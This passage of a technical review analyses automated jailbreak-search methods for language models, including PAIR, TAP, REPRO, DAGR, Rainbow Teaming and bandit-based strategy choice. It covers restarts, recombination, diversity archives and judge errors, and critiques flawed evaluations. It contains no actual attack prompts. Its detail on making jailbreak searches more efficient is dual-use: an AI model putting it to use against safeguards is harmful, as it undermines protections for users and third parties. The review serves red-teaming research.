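where the sum covers every other model B, N is the number of models, and R_{B,A} is the average number of rounds that B needs to jailbreak A. The published values leave out the division by N − 1. GPT-4's value of 15.0, for instance, is its total of 38.3 rounds as a target minus its total of 23.3 as an attacker. Dividing by 7 gives 2.1. The omission does not change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every model, but it makes the differences look seven times as large as the formula says they are.

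More fundamentally, the measure penalises models for refusing to attack. Llama 2 7B sometimes refused to act as the Evaluator, which forced the search to restart and used up rounds. Its refusals to help with jailbreaks therefore lowered its safety score.

The round counts also depend on how well each attacker judges its own success. On 40 hand-labelled replies, the attackers' accuracy ranged from 67.5% for Vicuna to 87.5% for GPT-4. A low count may mean that the attacker was effective or that it mistook a failed attempt for a success.

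### The single test of the Optimizer

The only comparison with and without the Optimizer is a case study in which Gemini attacked itself on misinformation. It failed for ten rounds without the Optimizer but succeeded within a few rounds with it. Zhang and colleagues found the failure surprising because they expected a model to be good at exploiting its own weaknesses. Their other results do not consistently support this expectation. Self-attacks took fewer rounds on average than attacks on other models when the topic was misinformation (2.3 against 4.2), but more when it was insults (7.8 against 5.4).

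In the published extract from the failed run, the scenario in round 5 is identical to the one in round 4, and the scenario in round 7 is the one from round 6 with nine words added. A simple text comparison would have caught this repetition without running averages.

The extract also suggests that Gemini was partly declining to play the attacker, which would be a different cause of the failure. Most of the scenario is sensible advice about checking information against reliable sources, and in round 4 the Evaluator recommends a text that corrects a false claim about vaccines. Gemini's later suggestions were more hostile, but they changed the scenario only gradually.

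The successful run is about a different subject, offensive speech, and its scenario was already openly adversarial before the Optimizer's only intervention in the extract. The Optimizer suggested adding a hypothetical task, and the Generator kept the scenario word for word and added a few sentences at the end. The two runs therefore differed in subject and in how readily the attacker wrote adversarial scenarios, as well as in the use of the Optimizer.

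Neither extract gives values for g_t, m_t or v_t. The Optimizer's suggestion doesn't resemble any of the prepared sentences, so a language model may have written it with little or no influence from the numbers.

Even with the Optimizer, Gemini needed an average of 14 rounds to jailbreak itself on violence, 11.3 on crime and 13.7 on insults. Ten rounds without success are therefore not unusual, and one failure of that length is weak evidence about the effect of removing the Optimizer.

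A proper test would start many searches from the same opening scenarios and give each the same number of calls to the target. One group would use the Optimizer, and another would use only the Evaluator's advice. A third would get a fixed request for a different approach after every failure, and a fourth would get the Optimizer's sentences in random order. The third group is needed because a plain request for diversity achieved half of REVOLVE's gain on object counting, and the fourth because prompts improved in Melcer and colleagues' experiments even when the feedback was wrong. If the fixed request worked as well as the Optimizer, the tester could drop the running averages.

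## Restarts, branching and recombination

A program can change the prompt that a stuck attacker works from, instead of advising the attacker to change its approach. It can discard the history and restart, develop several prompts in parallel, or have the attacker combine features of different prompts into a new one. Restarts are the best understood of these, because computer scientists worked out the mathematics of restarting for other kinds of search long before anyone automated jailbreaking.

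### When a restart pays

A restart helps only if the chance of success per round falls within a single behaviour. Take a behaviour on which the attacker has a 20% chance in round 1, 10% in round 2, 5% in round 3 and 1% in every later round. Let S_t be the chance that the first t rounds all fail. With one call to the target per round, a search that restarts after every k failed rounds needs on average

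(S_0 + S_1 + … + S_{k−1})/(1 − S_k)

calls to succeed. For k = 3 this is (1 + 0.8 + 0.72)/(1 − 0.684), or about 8. Restarting after every round takes only 5 calls. Never restarting takes 71, because 68% of searches reach round 4 and then need another 100 calls on average.

The table compares this behaviour with a case in which the attacker learns from its failures, so its chance of success rises from 1% to 5% and then to 20%, where it stays.

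| Restart | Average calls, falling chance | Average calls, rising chance |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | 5 | 100 |
| After every third round | 8 | 12 |
| After every tenth round | 20 | 7.0 |
| Never | 71 | 6.7 |

Restarting an attacker that learns throws away what it has learned. If the chance is the same in every round, restarts make no difference.

The success rate across a whole test set may fall only because the easy behaviours have dropped out, so a fall is not in itself a reason to restart. Restarting does not make the remaining behaviours any easier.

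A restart can replace a bad opening. In the earlier example, only a fifth of openings used an approach that could work, and prompts with such an approach succeeded half the time. If the attacker never changes its approach, its chance of success on that one behaviour falls from 10% in round 1 to 5.6% in round 2 and 2.9% in round 3, because the searches still running are increasingly those with an approach that cannot work. Restarting after every round keeps the chance at 10%, so a success takes 10 calls on average. A restart helps only if the new opening differs from the old one, and an attacker with a narrow range may open with the same approach again.

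A tester who has recorded several long runs on each behaviour can estimate S_t from the logs and compare restart times without new calls to the target. The Gemini experiment was effectively such a comparison, and restarting after every turn worked best at every budget above one. PAIR runs 30 streams of three rounds each, which amounts to restarting after every third round, but in parallel.

### Restarting without knowing the curve

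The older theory of restarts concerns randomised algorithms that always find a solution eventually but take an unpredictable amount of time. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) describes two strategies introduced by Luby and colleagues. The first restarts after a fixed number of steps, which is optimal if the number is right, but choosing it requires detailed knowledge of the run times. The second, called the universal strategy, works without that knowledge by running the search for 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 steps and so on, with occasional longer runs. Its average time exceeds the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor.

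For the behaviour with the falling chance of success, the universal strategy takes about 6 calls, close to the optimum of 5. For the one with the rising chance, it takes about 19, almost three times as many as without restarts. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out that the strategy can do worse than no restarts at all, although it cannot do much worse than the best regular restarts.

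Lorenz's criterion is that restarts help if, at some point in a search that has not yet succeeded, the expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a new search. In the example with the falling chance, a search that has failed three times needs another 100 calls on average, while a new one needs 71. A quicker check is whether the median time is less than half the mean. The example only just passes, with a median of 35 calls and a mean of 71, even though restarts reduce the mean to 5. A search that fails this check may therefore still benefit from restarts.

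Many local search algorithms have roughly log-normal run times. Lorenz proves that for such algorithms there is always a restart time that shortens the average run. But the gain is marginal unless run times vary widely.

### Keeping the best prompt so far

A milder remedy than a full restart is to return to the best prompt so far whenever a revision fails to improve on it. *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses this rule, known as greedy acceptance. Its attacker revises prompts by combining transformations from a human-written list of seven. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the program adopts a revision only if its reply scores higher than the current best prompt's. The judge also rates how close each prompt is to the original request, so that the program can discard revisions that have drifted from it.

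Greedy acceptance stops a series of revisions from getting worse, but it can trap the search. For example, a prompt that scores 4 might score 10 after two changes, even though either change alone would lower its score to 3. The program rejects each change on its own, so the attacker can succeed only by making both at once.

Judge errors can also trap the program. If the judge mistakenly gives a weak prompt a 7, the program will reject better revisions that correctly score 5 or 6. The mistake persists because the program does not score the old prompt again. When the target refuses everything, all scores are equally low, so no revision counts as an improvement and every attempt remains a variation on the opening prompt. A restart with a new opening would escape all three traps. The program could also occasionally accept a lower-scoring revision, as the optimisation method simulated annealing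 does.

CoP's results provide little evidence about the rule, because most of its searches were too short. Successful searches took 1.36 calls on average against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.51 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the published algorithm, the first call tests the opening prompt. If the averages include that call, at least 64% of the successes against Gemini needed no revision.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to jailbreak, with a success rate of 38% and a reported average of 16.08 calls per success. That average is doubtful, because Xiong and colleagues tested 50 requests on this model, so 19 succeeded, and no whole number of calls divided by 19 gives 16.08. The average may include failed searches, in which case the successful ones took only about 8 to 10 calls each. A correct average of 16.08 would be good evidence that revision helped, because the limit was 20 rounds of revision and the average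 could not have exceeded 11 if the chance of success had stayed constant or fallen from round to round.

### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which keeps several candidate prompts at a time instead of one. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search that keeps at most W prompts each round and has the attacker write b revisions of each. A round has four steps.

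1. The attacker writes the revisions, with access to the history of the prompt it is revising.
2. An evaluator model discards revisions that have strayed from the original request, before they cost a call to the target.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the replies.
4. If no reply is a success, the program keeps the W prompts with the highest scores.

If W is 10 and b is 4, the attacker writes up to 40 revisions per round and keeps the best ten. A prompt that scores 3 can therefore be kept alongside one that scores 4, so the search can still take the two-step route that greedy acceptance blocks.

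The surviving prompts may still become similar, because the program selects them only by score. For example, if W and b are both 4, and all four revisions of one prompt score 5 while every other revision scores 4, the next round consists entirely of that prompt's revisions.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching and pruning from TAP one at a time and tested each version on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many calls. In the main comparison on GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 calls, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7.

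These rates come from tests on an earlier generation of target models. TAP still beat PAIR in Tan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, though both did poorly against Claude Haiku 5.5. In He and colleagues' tests, a tree search lost its early lead over random alterations. This could be because the surviving prompts grew alike, but other causes could produce the same reversal.

### Combining prompts

Genetic algorithms also keep a population of candidates. They create new ones by mutation, which changes a single parent, and by recombination (also called crossover), which combines parts of two or more parents. The best candidates survive into the next generation.

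Recombination is useful when different prompts each contain part of the solution. Suppose success requires two features, and the population contains one prompt with each. If a mutation adds the missing feature 5% of the time and a merge of the two prompts preserves both features 25% of the time, success takes an average of 20 attempts by mutation and four by merging. This works only if prompts with just one of the features score higher than prompts with neither, because otherwise selection would not favor keeping either parent.

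Cutting two prompts apart and joining the pieces often produces nonsense, so recent systems have a language model do the merging. In *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), one model writes the initial population of prompts, mutates individual prompts and combines pairs. *RedDarwin* (2026) evolves whole attack procedures instead of individual prompts. In its analysis, many of the strongest attacks came from new combinations of reusable mechanisms rather than from one dominant technique.

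However, most combinations do not help. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple prompt transformations on 520 requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. A pair counted as an improvement only if both transformations were still present in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either one alone. Most pairs failed, often because one transformation undid or interfered with the other. In a few pairs the transformations reinforced each other, but which pairs did so depended on the target model.

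The two findings are compatible because Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, whereas an evolutionary search keeps only the few combinations that work. Recombination is therefore likely to waste many attempts, and it may be worthwhile only when the budget is large enough to allow for them.

### REPRO's population and restarts

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, October 2026) combines recombination with graduated restarts. The system's attacker is Mistral-7B, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the main experiments, the system searches for a separate prompt for each behaviour.

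The search begins with a population of 24 prompts. The attacker writes most or all of them as variations on one seed prompt, sampling at a high temperature. The judge marks each of the target's replies as a success or a failure, and failed prompts that drew partial compliance get a small bonus. The three best prompts, called elites, pass unchanged into the next generation.

The attacker then produces new prompts in two ways. It revises good prompts using strategies that the program selects, favouring those that have worked before but still trying others. It also identifies what each of two or three good prompts could contribute, then recombines them. The attacker reviews all these drafts and repairs or rejects the weak ones before any reach the target. The elites keep their old scores, so the first generation takes 24 calls and each later one takes 21.

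*Evolving Jailbreaks* described using a language model to recombine several parents seven months before Alotaibi and Ahmed, who believe they are the first in this field to use the technique.

Two mechanisms are meant to prevent a stall. The first increases the mutation rate and the number of offspring when the prompts in the population become too similar, as measured by the average distance between their embeddings. The second flags stagnation when the attack success rate has hardly improved over a window of recent generations. The window is 10 generations when the success rate is low, 15 when moderate and 20 when at least 80%, because late gains take longer to find.

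When the program detects stagnation, it restarts the search at one of five intensities. The mildest only raises the mutation rate. Stronger ones remove some of the elites and weaken the learned preferences among strategies. The strongest resets those preferences completely and lets the attacker return to kinds of strategy it had ruled out. If the search stagnates again after three restarts, the program stops and returns the best prompt found.

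Graduated restarts are a reasonable compromise when it is unclear whether the attacker is still learning, because a mild restart keeps most of what the search has found. But they come late, since ten generations take about 210 calls, more than twice PAIR's entire budget of 90.

The stagnation rule also makes little sense for a search on one behaviour. The success rate stays at 0 until the first success, which ends the search, so the rate cannot improve within any window. The rule should therefore trigger a restart about every ten generations, even if the replies are getting closer to compliance, and end a failing search after about 40. But the longest successful search lasted 266 generations, so the program must differ from its description.

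The longer windows do make sense in a separate experiment, where the system searched for one prompt that would work on 50 behaviours at once, because the success rate there can rise gradually. The search took 26 generations on Qwen3-8B, 89 on GPT-4o-mini and 193 on Llama 3.1 8B. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that they did not test the resulting prompts on any other behaviours.

### What REPRO's components contributed

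To find out which components mattered, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed four of them one at a time and ran each version on 50 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Each search could last up to 100 generations and started without any knowledge from earlier runs. The failure analysis component classifies each refusal and recommends what to try next.

| Version | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama 3.3 70B |
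|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
| Without failure analysis | 100% | 94% |
| Without recombination | 90% | 90% |
| Without adaptive strategy choice | 88% | 90% |
| Without elites | 90% | 94% |

All the versions improved at a similar pace at first and differed mainly in where they levelled off. On GPT-4o-mini, the versions without recombination, adaptive strategy choice or elites stopped after solving 88% to 90% of requests, while the full system solved the rest in the same number of generations. This suggests the plateaus were stagnation, because a different search with the same budget avoided them.

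The evidence is thin, however. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each version only once, and the gaps on GPT-4o-mini are only five or six requests. The full system's longest successful search on that model used 2,103 calls, exactly the number that 100 generations require, so it succeeded only in the last generation allowed.

After Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected for multiple comparisons, no version differed significantly from the full system. No difference could have reached significance, because any two versions disagreed on at most six requests. They estimate that reliably detecting gaps of this size would take 93 to 140 requests. A joint test of all five versions found a significant difference on GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.002) but not on Llama (p = 0.30).

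Failure analysis had no measurable benefit on either target. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it needs more than 100 generations to help. But 100 generations already take about 2,100 calls, so a component that helps only after that would be of little use to most testers.

All five versions tested included restarts, so the ablation cannot show whether the stagnation windows, the five intensities or the limit of three restarts contributed anything.

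Most searches in the main experiments probably never reached a restart. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's call counts for 211 behaviours across five targets, the median was 24 calls, the size of the opening population, so the median behaviour was solved before any mutation, recombination or selection. In most runs, though, up to eight of the 24 opening prompts could come from attacks that had succeeded on other behaviours. In the ablation, which did not allow this reuse, the full system's median was three generations, or 66 calls.

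A useful control would use the same number of calls to generate fresh populations of 24, each time from the seed prompt and without feedback. If these solved as many requests, the evolutionary part of the system would be unnecessary. The control would also help fill the gap in the ablation, because it amounts to restarting after every generation.

### REPRO's success rate of 100%

Alotaibi and Ahmed report, with several caveats, that REPRO succeeded against all 36 of their targets (including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1) on every behaviour they tested.

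The most serious problem is that the same judge, Qwen3-8B, guided the search and produced the reported success rate. The opening population alone gave it 24 chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful jailbreak.

To check their judge, Qwen3-8B, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 and a Mistral model re-score 365 stored replies. They write that Qwen was the strictest of the three, and that GPT-4 accepted the reply in 54 of its 60 disagreements with Qwen. Their table of counts shows the reverse, with Qwen accepting 237 replies, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. The table is more likely to be right than the text, because its totals agree across all three pairwise comparisons and Qwen's total is close to the 70% share of successes that the sample was designed to contain.

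If it is, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that Qwen had accepted, or 23%. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and a behaviour with one false success might have yielded a real one later, so the true success rate could differ from 77%. But the check no longer supports the claim that a different judge would have raised the reported rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed call for human ratings and a judge that plays no part in the search.

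The comparisons with other methods are also unreliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed copied the other methods' success rates from earlier papers, which used different judges, budgets and model versions. REPRO ran until it succeeded or reached its limit, and its longest search took 5,589 calls. The gap between its 100% success rate on Llama 2 7B and the 4% quoted for PAIR therefore reflects different amounts of search effort as well as different methods.

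Finally, the system carried its successful prompts and its list of strategies from one run to the next, and the list grew from 37 strategies to 58. The attacker therefore had more stored prompts and strategies to use against later targets than against earlier ones, so the 36 results are not independent, and some of the later successes may be due more to stored attacks than to the search.

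## Keeping attacks different: novelty, archives and strategy choice

A restart may begin with the same approach as before, and a search that keeps only its highest-scoring prompts may end up with near-copies of a single prompt. A tester can keep attacks varied without training the attacker by asking it for prompts unlike the earlier ones, reserving a place in the search for each kind of attack, or having a program choose the strategy.

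Varying the attacks might make a search more likely to elicit a particular behaviour and might also reveal more of the target's weaknesses, but a method can do one without the other.

### Asking for something new, then refining it

In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) examined searches by the tree search TAP and found that the judge's score jumped from 1 to 10 in a single step. They argue that refining the best failed attempt makes little sense if scores do not improve gradually. Their method, DAGR, alternates between large and small changes.

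1. The attacker sees up to five earlier prompts and writes one that differs from them as much as possible. A checking model sends it back until it is on topic.
2. The target answers, and the judge scores the reply.
3. After a failure, the program stores the prompt, and the attacker writes five close variants that disguise sensitive wording.
4. If the variants also fail, the next round begins with another new prompt.

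One pass of five rounds makes at most 30 calls to the target.

To find the best balance between new prompts and variants, Zhao and colleagues tried different splits of a fixed total of 24 prompts.

| New prompts | Close variants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 55% |
| 5 | 19 | 75% |
| 8 | 16 | 60% |
| 24 | 0 | 55% |

Asking for something new every time did no better than rewording a single prompt. This would be surprising if the variants only repeated the same approach. In the earlier example, where only a fifth of approaches could work, 24 prompts would succeed 92% of the time if each used a new approach, but at most 20% of the time if they all used the same one. The variants may therefore have improved on the prompts they came from, or the attacker may have chosen worse approaches because it had to keep finding new ones. The result could also be due to chance, since all the percentages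 are multiples of five and the test may have used as few as 20 requests. The gap between 75% and 55% would then be only four requests.

In the Gemini experiment, an attacker that had to build on its earlier attempts did worse than one that saw none. DAGR's attacker also sees earlier attempts, but it has to depart from them. It did best with three to five prompts in memory, succeeding on 75% of requests, and did worse with none. A record of failures may therefore help if the attacker is told to avoid repeating them. However, the attacker makes its variants by editing the latest prompt in memory, so an empty memory may also have made the variants worse. With eight prompts, success fell to 50%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the text exceeding the attacker's context window.

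In the main comparison of 200 HarmBench requests, DAGR succeeded 91.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 87.2% against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 29% and 30% for PAIR. It also made far fewer calls on average, even counting those to the attacker and the judge. But the comparison gave each method 15 minutes per request instead of a fixed number of calls, and a time limit can cut a slow method short. TAP takes about 20 times as long as DAGR without a time limit.

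The success rates are also suspicious. PAIR succeeded on 28.5% of requests against Vicuna-13B and 29% against Llama 2, although Chao and colleagues had found Vicuna very easy to jailbreak and Llama 2 very hard. The judge may be partly responsible. It checks whether the reply contains a refusal and whether the reply directly addresses the attacker's prompt, so a harmless answer to a watered-down prompt can count as a success.

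### An archive with a cell for each kind of attack

Unlike DAGR, which relies on the attacker to judge what counts as different, an archive uses categories that the tester defines. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), needs a score f(x) for each candidate x and a descriptor d(x) of its kind. The descriptors form a grid, and each cell holds the highest-scoring candidate of its kind so far, called the elite. For prompts, the rows might be strategies and the columns topics.

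After filling some cells with random candidates, the algorithm repeats three steps.

1. It picks a filled cell at random and creates a revised version of its prompt.
2. It scores the new prompt and finds the cell where it belongs.
3. It stores the new prompt if that cell is empty or the new score beats the elite's. Otherwise it discards the new prompt.

Suppose cells A, B and C hold prompts that score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a revision that belongs in cell A scores 0.6. A search that kept its best three prompts would drop the one in C, the only prompt of its kind. MAP-Elites discards the revision, because A already has a better prompt. If the next revision of A's prompt belongs in C and scores 0.2, it replaces the prompt there. Progress on one kind of attack can therefore help another, even though prompts compete only within their own cell.

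*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this algorithm to red-teaming, with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The program first chooses a cell, favouring those with weak prompts, and asks the attacker to rewrite an existing prompt to fit that cell's risk category and attack style. It rejects rewrites whose wording is too close to the original. A judge then compares the replies to the new prompt with the replies to the cell's current elite. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because a search that uses scores can't recognise a better prompt once one has the maximum score.

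After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and from Llama 3 8B, according to GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are shares of finished prompts, not of behaviours. The search had tried about 20 candidates per cell on average.

The full Rainbow Teaming method did better against Llama 2 7B than two control runs. In one, the attacker wrote new prompts without using the archive, which is close to a baseline of fresh attempts. In the other, it revised prompts only within their own cells. Reusing earlier prompts therefore helped, and so did moving them between cells. Fresh attempts had won in the Gemini experiment. The results may differ because Rainbow Teaming makes the attacker change the kind of attack at every step, or because fresh attempts succeed less often against Llama 2.

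If the cell is chosen in advance, the prompts stored in it may not match its label. No classifier sorts the new prompts, so the label shows only what the attacker was told to write. If the attacker ignored the requested style, ten cells could contain the same approach.

An archive also records only the differences its designer chose as axes. Two prompts with the same strategy and topic but in different languages share a cell, so the algorithm throws one away. One approach applied to ten topics fills ten cells, which makes the archive look varied. *RainbowPlus* (2025) reduces the first problem by keeping several prompts in each cell. It also tests versions limited to one prompt per cell, for a fair comparison with Rainbow Teaming.

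A broad archive can be of little use to a tester with a fixed list of behaviours. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on HarmBench, including its own, which chooses among published attacks. The table gives each method's success rate and number of model calls, counting calls to attackers, judges and targets.

| Method | Calls before the test | Calls per test case (Llama 3.1 70B) | Success on Llama 3.1 70B | Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
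|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | none | 26 | 60% | 4% |
| TAP | none | 762 | 60% | 5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 6,000 | 4 | 18% | 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60,000 | 8 | 67% | 2% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 14 | 82% | 28% |

The methods' budgets are too unequal to rank them from the table. Those that make only a few calls per test case also make thousands beforehand, and that preparation is worthwhile only if the tester reuses its results on many behaviours. Even so, Rainbow Teaming's 18% shows that an archive full of successful prompts for broad risk categories can leave most specific requests unsolved.

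### Runs that end in different places

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used MAP-Elites to compare four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The grid combined six strategies, six ways of encoding text and eight harm categories, for a total of 288 cells, but the published results cover only seven categories, or 252 cells. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, using a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) each time.

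An attack counted as a success if a judge model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. Each archive rate below is the share of stored attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Plain requests | Archive | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 10.6 points |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 1.3 points |
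| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 4.2 points |

Safety did not improve steadily with each Gemma generation. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher attack success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. However, with three runs per model, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

The spread between runs matters more for studying stalls. On cybercrime requests to Gemma 2, the three runs reached 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0%. On copyright requests to Gemma 4, two runs reached 2.8% and the third 69.4%. The low runs had very probably stagnated, since the same search with the same budget did far better from another seed. A tester who made only one run could have concluded that Gemma 4 was almost immune to copyright attacks. The archive kept a place for each kind of attack but did not ensure that the search found a good attack of that kind.

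The copyright figures also depend heavily on the judge. When a larger model checked 46 replies that the judge had called harmful, it agreed on 34, but on only 5 of the 10 that concerned copyright. The first version of Mitra's study counted every non-refusal as a success, which put the overall rates between 34% and 69%. The search still gives some credit for relevant but harmless replies, so it may settle on attacks that avoid refusal without producing harmful replies.

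It is unclear how much the evolutionary search contributed. The baseline sent 400 plain requests once each, while the search made 10,000 attempts (200 generations of 50 candidates), or about 40 per cell. Choosing the best of 40 random attempts would also have beaten a single plain request. A matched control would fill the grid with 10,000 randomly composed attacks. The search may not be necessary. If an attack consists only of a strategy, an encoding and one of the 400 requests, there are 14,400 possible attacks, and testing them all would take only 44% more calls than one run.

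### Choosing among known strategies

A tester with a list of strategies has to decide how often to use each one. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each attempt can exploit the option with the best record or explore one that might be better.

Suppose strategy A has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries and strategy B in 1 of 2. A greedy program, which always picks the strategy with the highest success rate so far, chooses A. It won't try B again as long as A's rate stays above 50%, even though two tries are too few to estimate B's true success rate reliably.

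One remedy is an exploration bonus for strategies with few tries. A common rule picks the strategy with the highest value of

s/n + √(2·ln t/n)

where s is the number of successes with that strategy, n the number of tries, and t the total number of tries with all strategies. In the example, A gets 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and B gets 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, so the program tries B next. The bonus shrinks as B accumulates tries.

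Thompson sampling makes the choice partly random. For each strategy, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true success rate, draws one value from each distribution and uses the strategy with the highest draw. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, a strategy's distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). That gives Beta(9, 3) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B. B's draw is higher about 18% of the time, so the program uses A for most attempts but still tests B occasionally.

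These rules also help when nothing has worked. If one strategy has failed ten times and another twice, both have a success rate of 0, so a greedy program ranks them equally. Thompson sampling picks the less-tested strategy 79% of the time, which moves a stuck search away from an approach that has already failed many times.

But both rules explore only to find the best strategy, and once the evidence is clear, they use that strategy for almost every attempt. Judge errors can also lead them to the wrong strategy. If strategy A really succeeds 10% of the time, while strategy B never does but gets replies that the judge wrongly accepts 20% of the time, the program will settle on B. AutoRedTeamer gives a language model each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, and lets it choose. The model is instructed to balance exploring and exploiting, but no formula guarantees that a rarely used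 attack will be tried again.

### Learning which combinations work

With thousands of strategies, a program cannot try each one often enough to learn its success rate. WildTeaming, an earlier system, draws at random from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics from the internet and combines them into instructions for the attacker. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics.

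*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a form of Thompson sampling that can generalise. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations and represents each by the embeddings of its parts. A small neural network, with about 2,200 weights when there is one tactic per request, predicts the success of each combination. The program then draws a value for each combination from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance is larger for combinations unlike those already tried. The attacker receives the combination with the highest value, and the judge's verdict updates the network. Because similar texts have similar embeddings, one success also raises the predictions for related, untried combinations.

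The program blocks a combination after it succeeds, to prevent direct repetition. The setting λ controls how much the search explores. Zymet and colleagues compared an exploratory version and an aggressive one with WildTeaming's random choice, using 10,000 trials per run. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

| Target | Random choice | Exploratory version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
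| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Only the aggressive version of the system more than doubled the random method's success rate, although Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that gain for the system as a whole. The exploratory version's success rate was between a third and three-quarters higher than the random method's, so more exploration led to many fewer successes in this system.

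These rates also differ from the usual attack success rate, because the program chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic. It can therefore raise its success rate by choosing easier requests. In the earlier set of 1,000 easy and hard behaviours, a program that chose at random would succeed in 26% of trials, but one that learned to choose only the easy behaviours would approach 50% without writing better attacks. It would also stop testing the requests that the target handles well.

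The study measures variety in two ways. The first is the number of different requests among the successful attacks, which tends to rise with the number of successes. Against Llama 3 70B, the random method had 876 successes, so it could have covered at most 876 requests, while the aggressive version had 4,500. A fair comparison would draw equal numbers of successes from each method. The second measure is the average similarity between embeddings, which falls if the requests differ in subject, even if the attacker uses the same tactic each time. According to Help Net Security, the successful tactics against Llama 3 70B fell into nine families, and four familiar ones accounted for most successes. The system seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than discovered new kinds.

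On HarmBench, the system eventually succeeded on nearly every behaviour, with up to 150 attempts at each after 10,000 trials of learning. The figures for rival methods came from earlier publications. For these reasons, this comparison was not matched, unlike the one with random choice.

### Strategy libraries and strategy collapse

A program can also build its own list of strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo uses a language model to summarise what worked in earlier attempts and stores the summaries in a library for later requests. This saves the attacker from rediscovering the same approach for each behaviour, but an approach enters the library only after it has worked, so the library tends to grow around what already succeeds. Zymet and colleagues say that such a system found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. AutoDAN-Turbo also used 60,000 preparatory calls in Zhou and colleagues' test,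 and a limit on target calls, such as Tan and colleagues' limit of ten, can leave such calls uncounted.

In *STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this narrowing "strategy collapse" and attribute it to searches overusing high-reward strategies. STAR separates inventing strategies from writing prompts. It starts with 100 strategies written by a language model. For each one, it finds a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model describe that strategy when added to its internal activations. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which the vectors differ. To create a new strategy, STAR adds a random mixture of these directions to the average vector and has the model write a description.

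Liu and colleagues generated 500 strategies this way and compared them with 500 from AutoDAN-Turbo. STAR's strategies were more diverse, but how much more depends on the measure. The average cosine distance between strategies was about 60% higher for STAR (0.51 versus 0.32). However, STAR's strategies occupied only 12% more cells in a grid of the embedding space, and their Shannon index, which measures how evenly strategies spread across clusters, was only 2% higher. Reading the strategies gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues found that STAR's included several kinds missing from the original 100, while AutoDAN-Turbo's covered only a few patterns.

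A test with smaller starting sets shows how loosely variety and success can be connected. The success rates are for Llama 2 7B.

| Starting strategies | Average distance between new strategies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 77% |

The distance almost tripled, but the success rate hardly changed, possibly because STAR's prompt writer, which Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, can make almost any strategy work. With the full set, the trained writer succeeded on 77% of requests, compared with 30% without training or examples. Five strategies chosen at random for each request did nearly as well (75%) as the five most effective ones. The choice of strategies still mattered somewhat, since the rate fell to 49% with strategies written by the small model Gemma 1.1 7B.

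STAR's comparison used five prompts per request for every method, but it did not equalise the computation spent on training or on finding those prompts. The gap between STAR's 77% and PAIR's 25% on Llama 2 therefore cannot be attributed to strategy variety alone.

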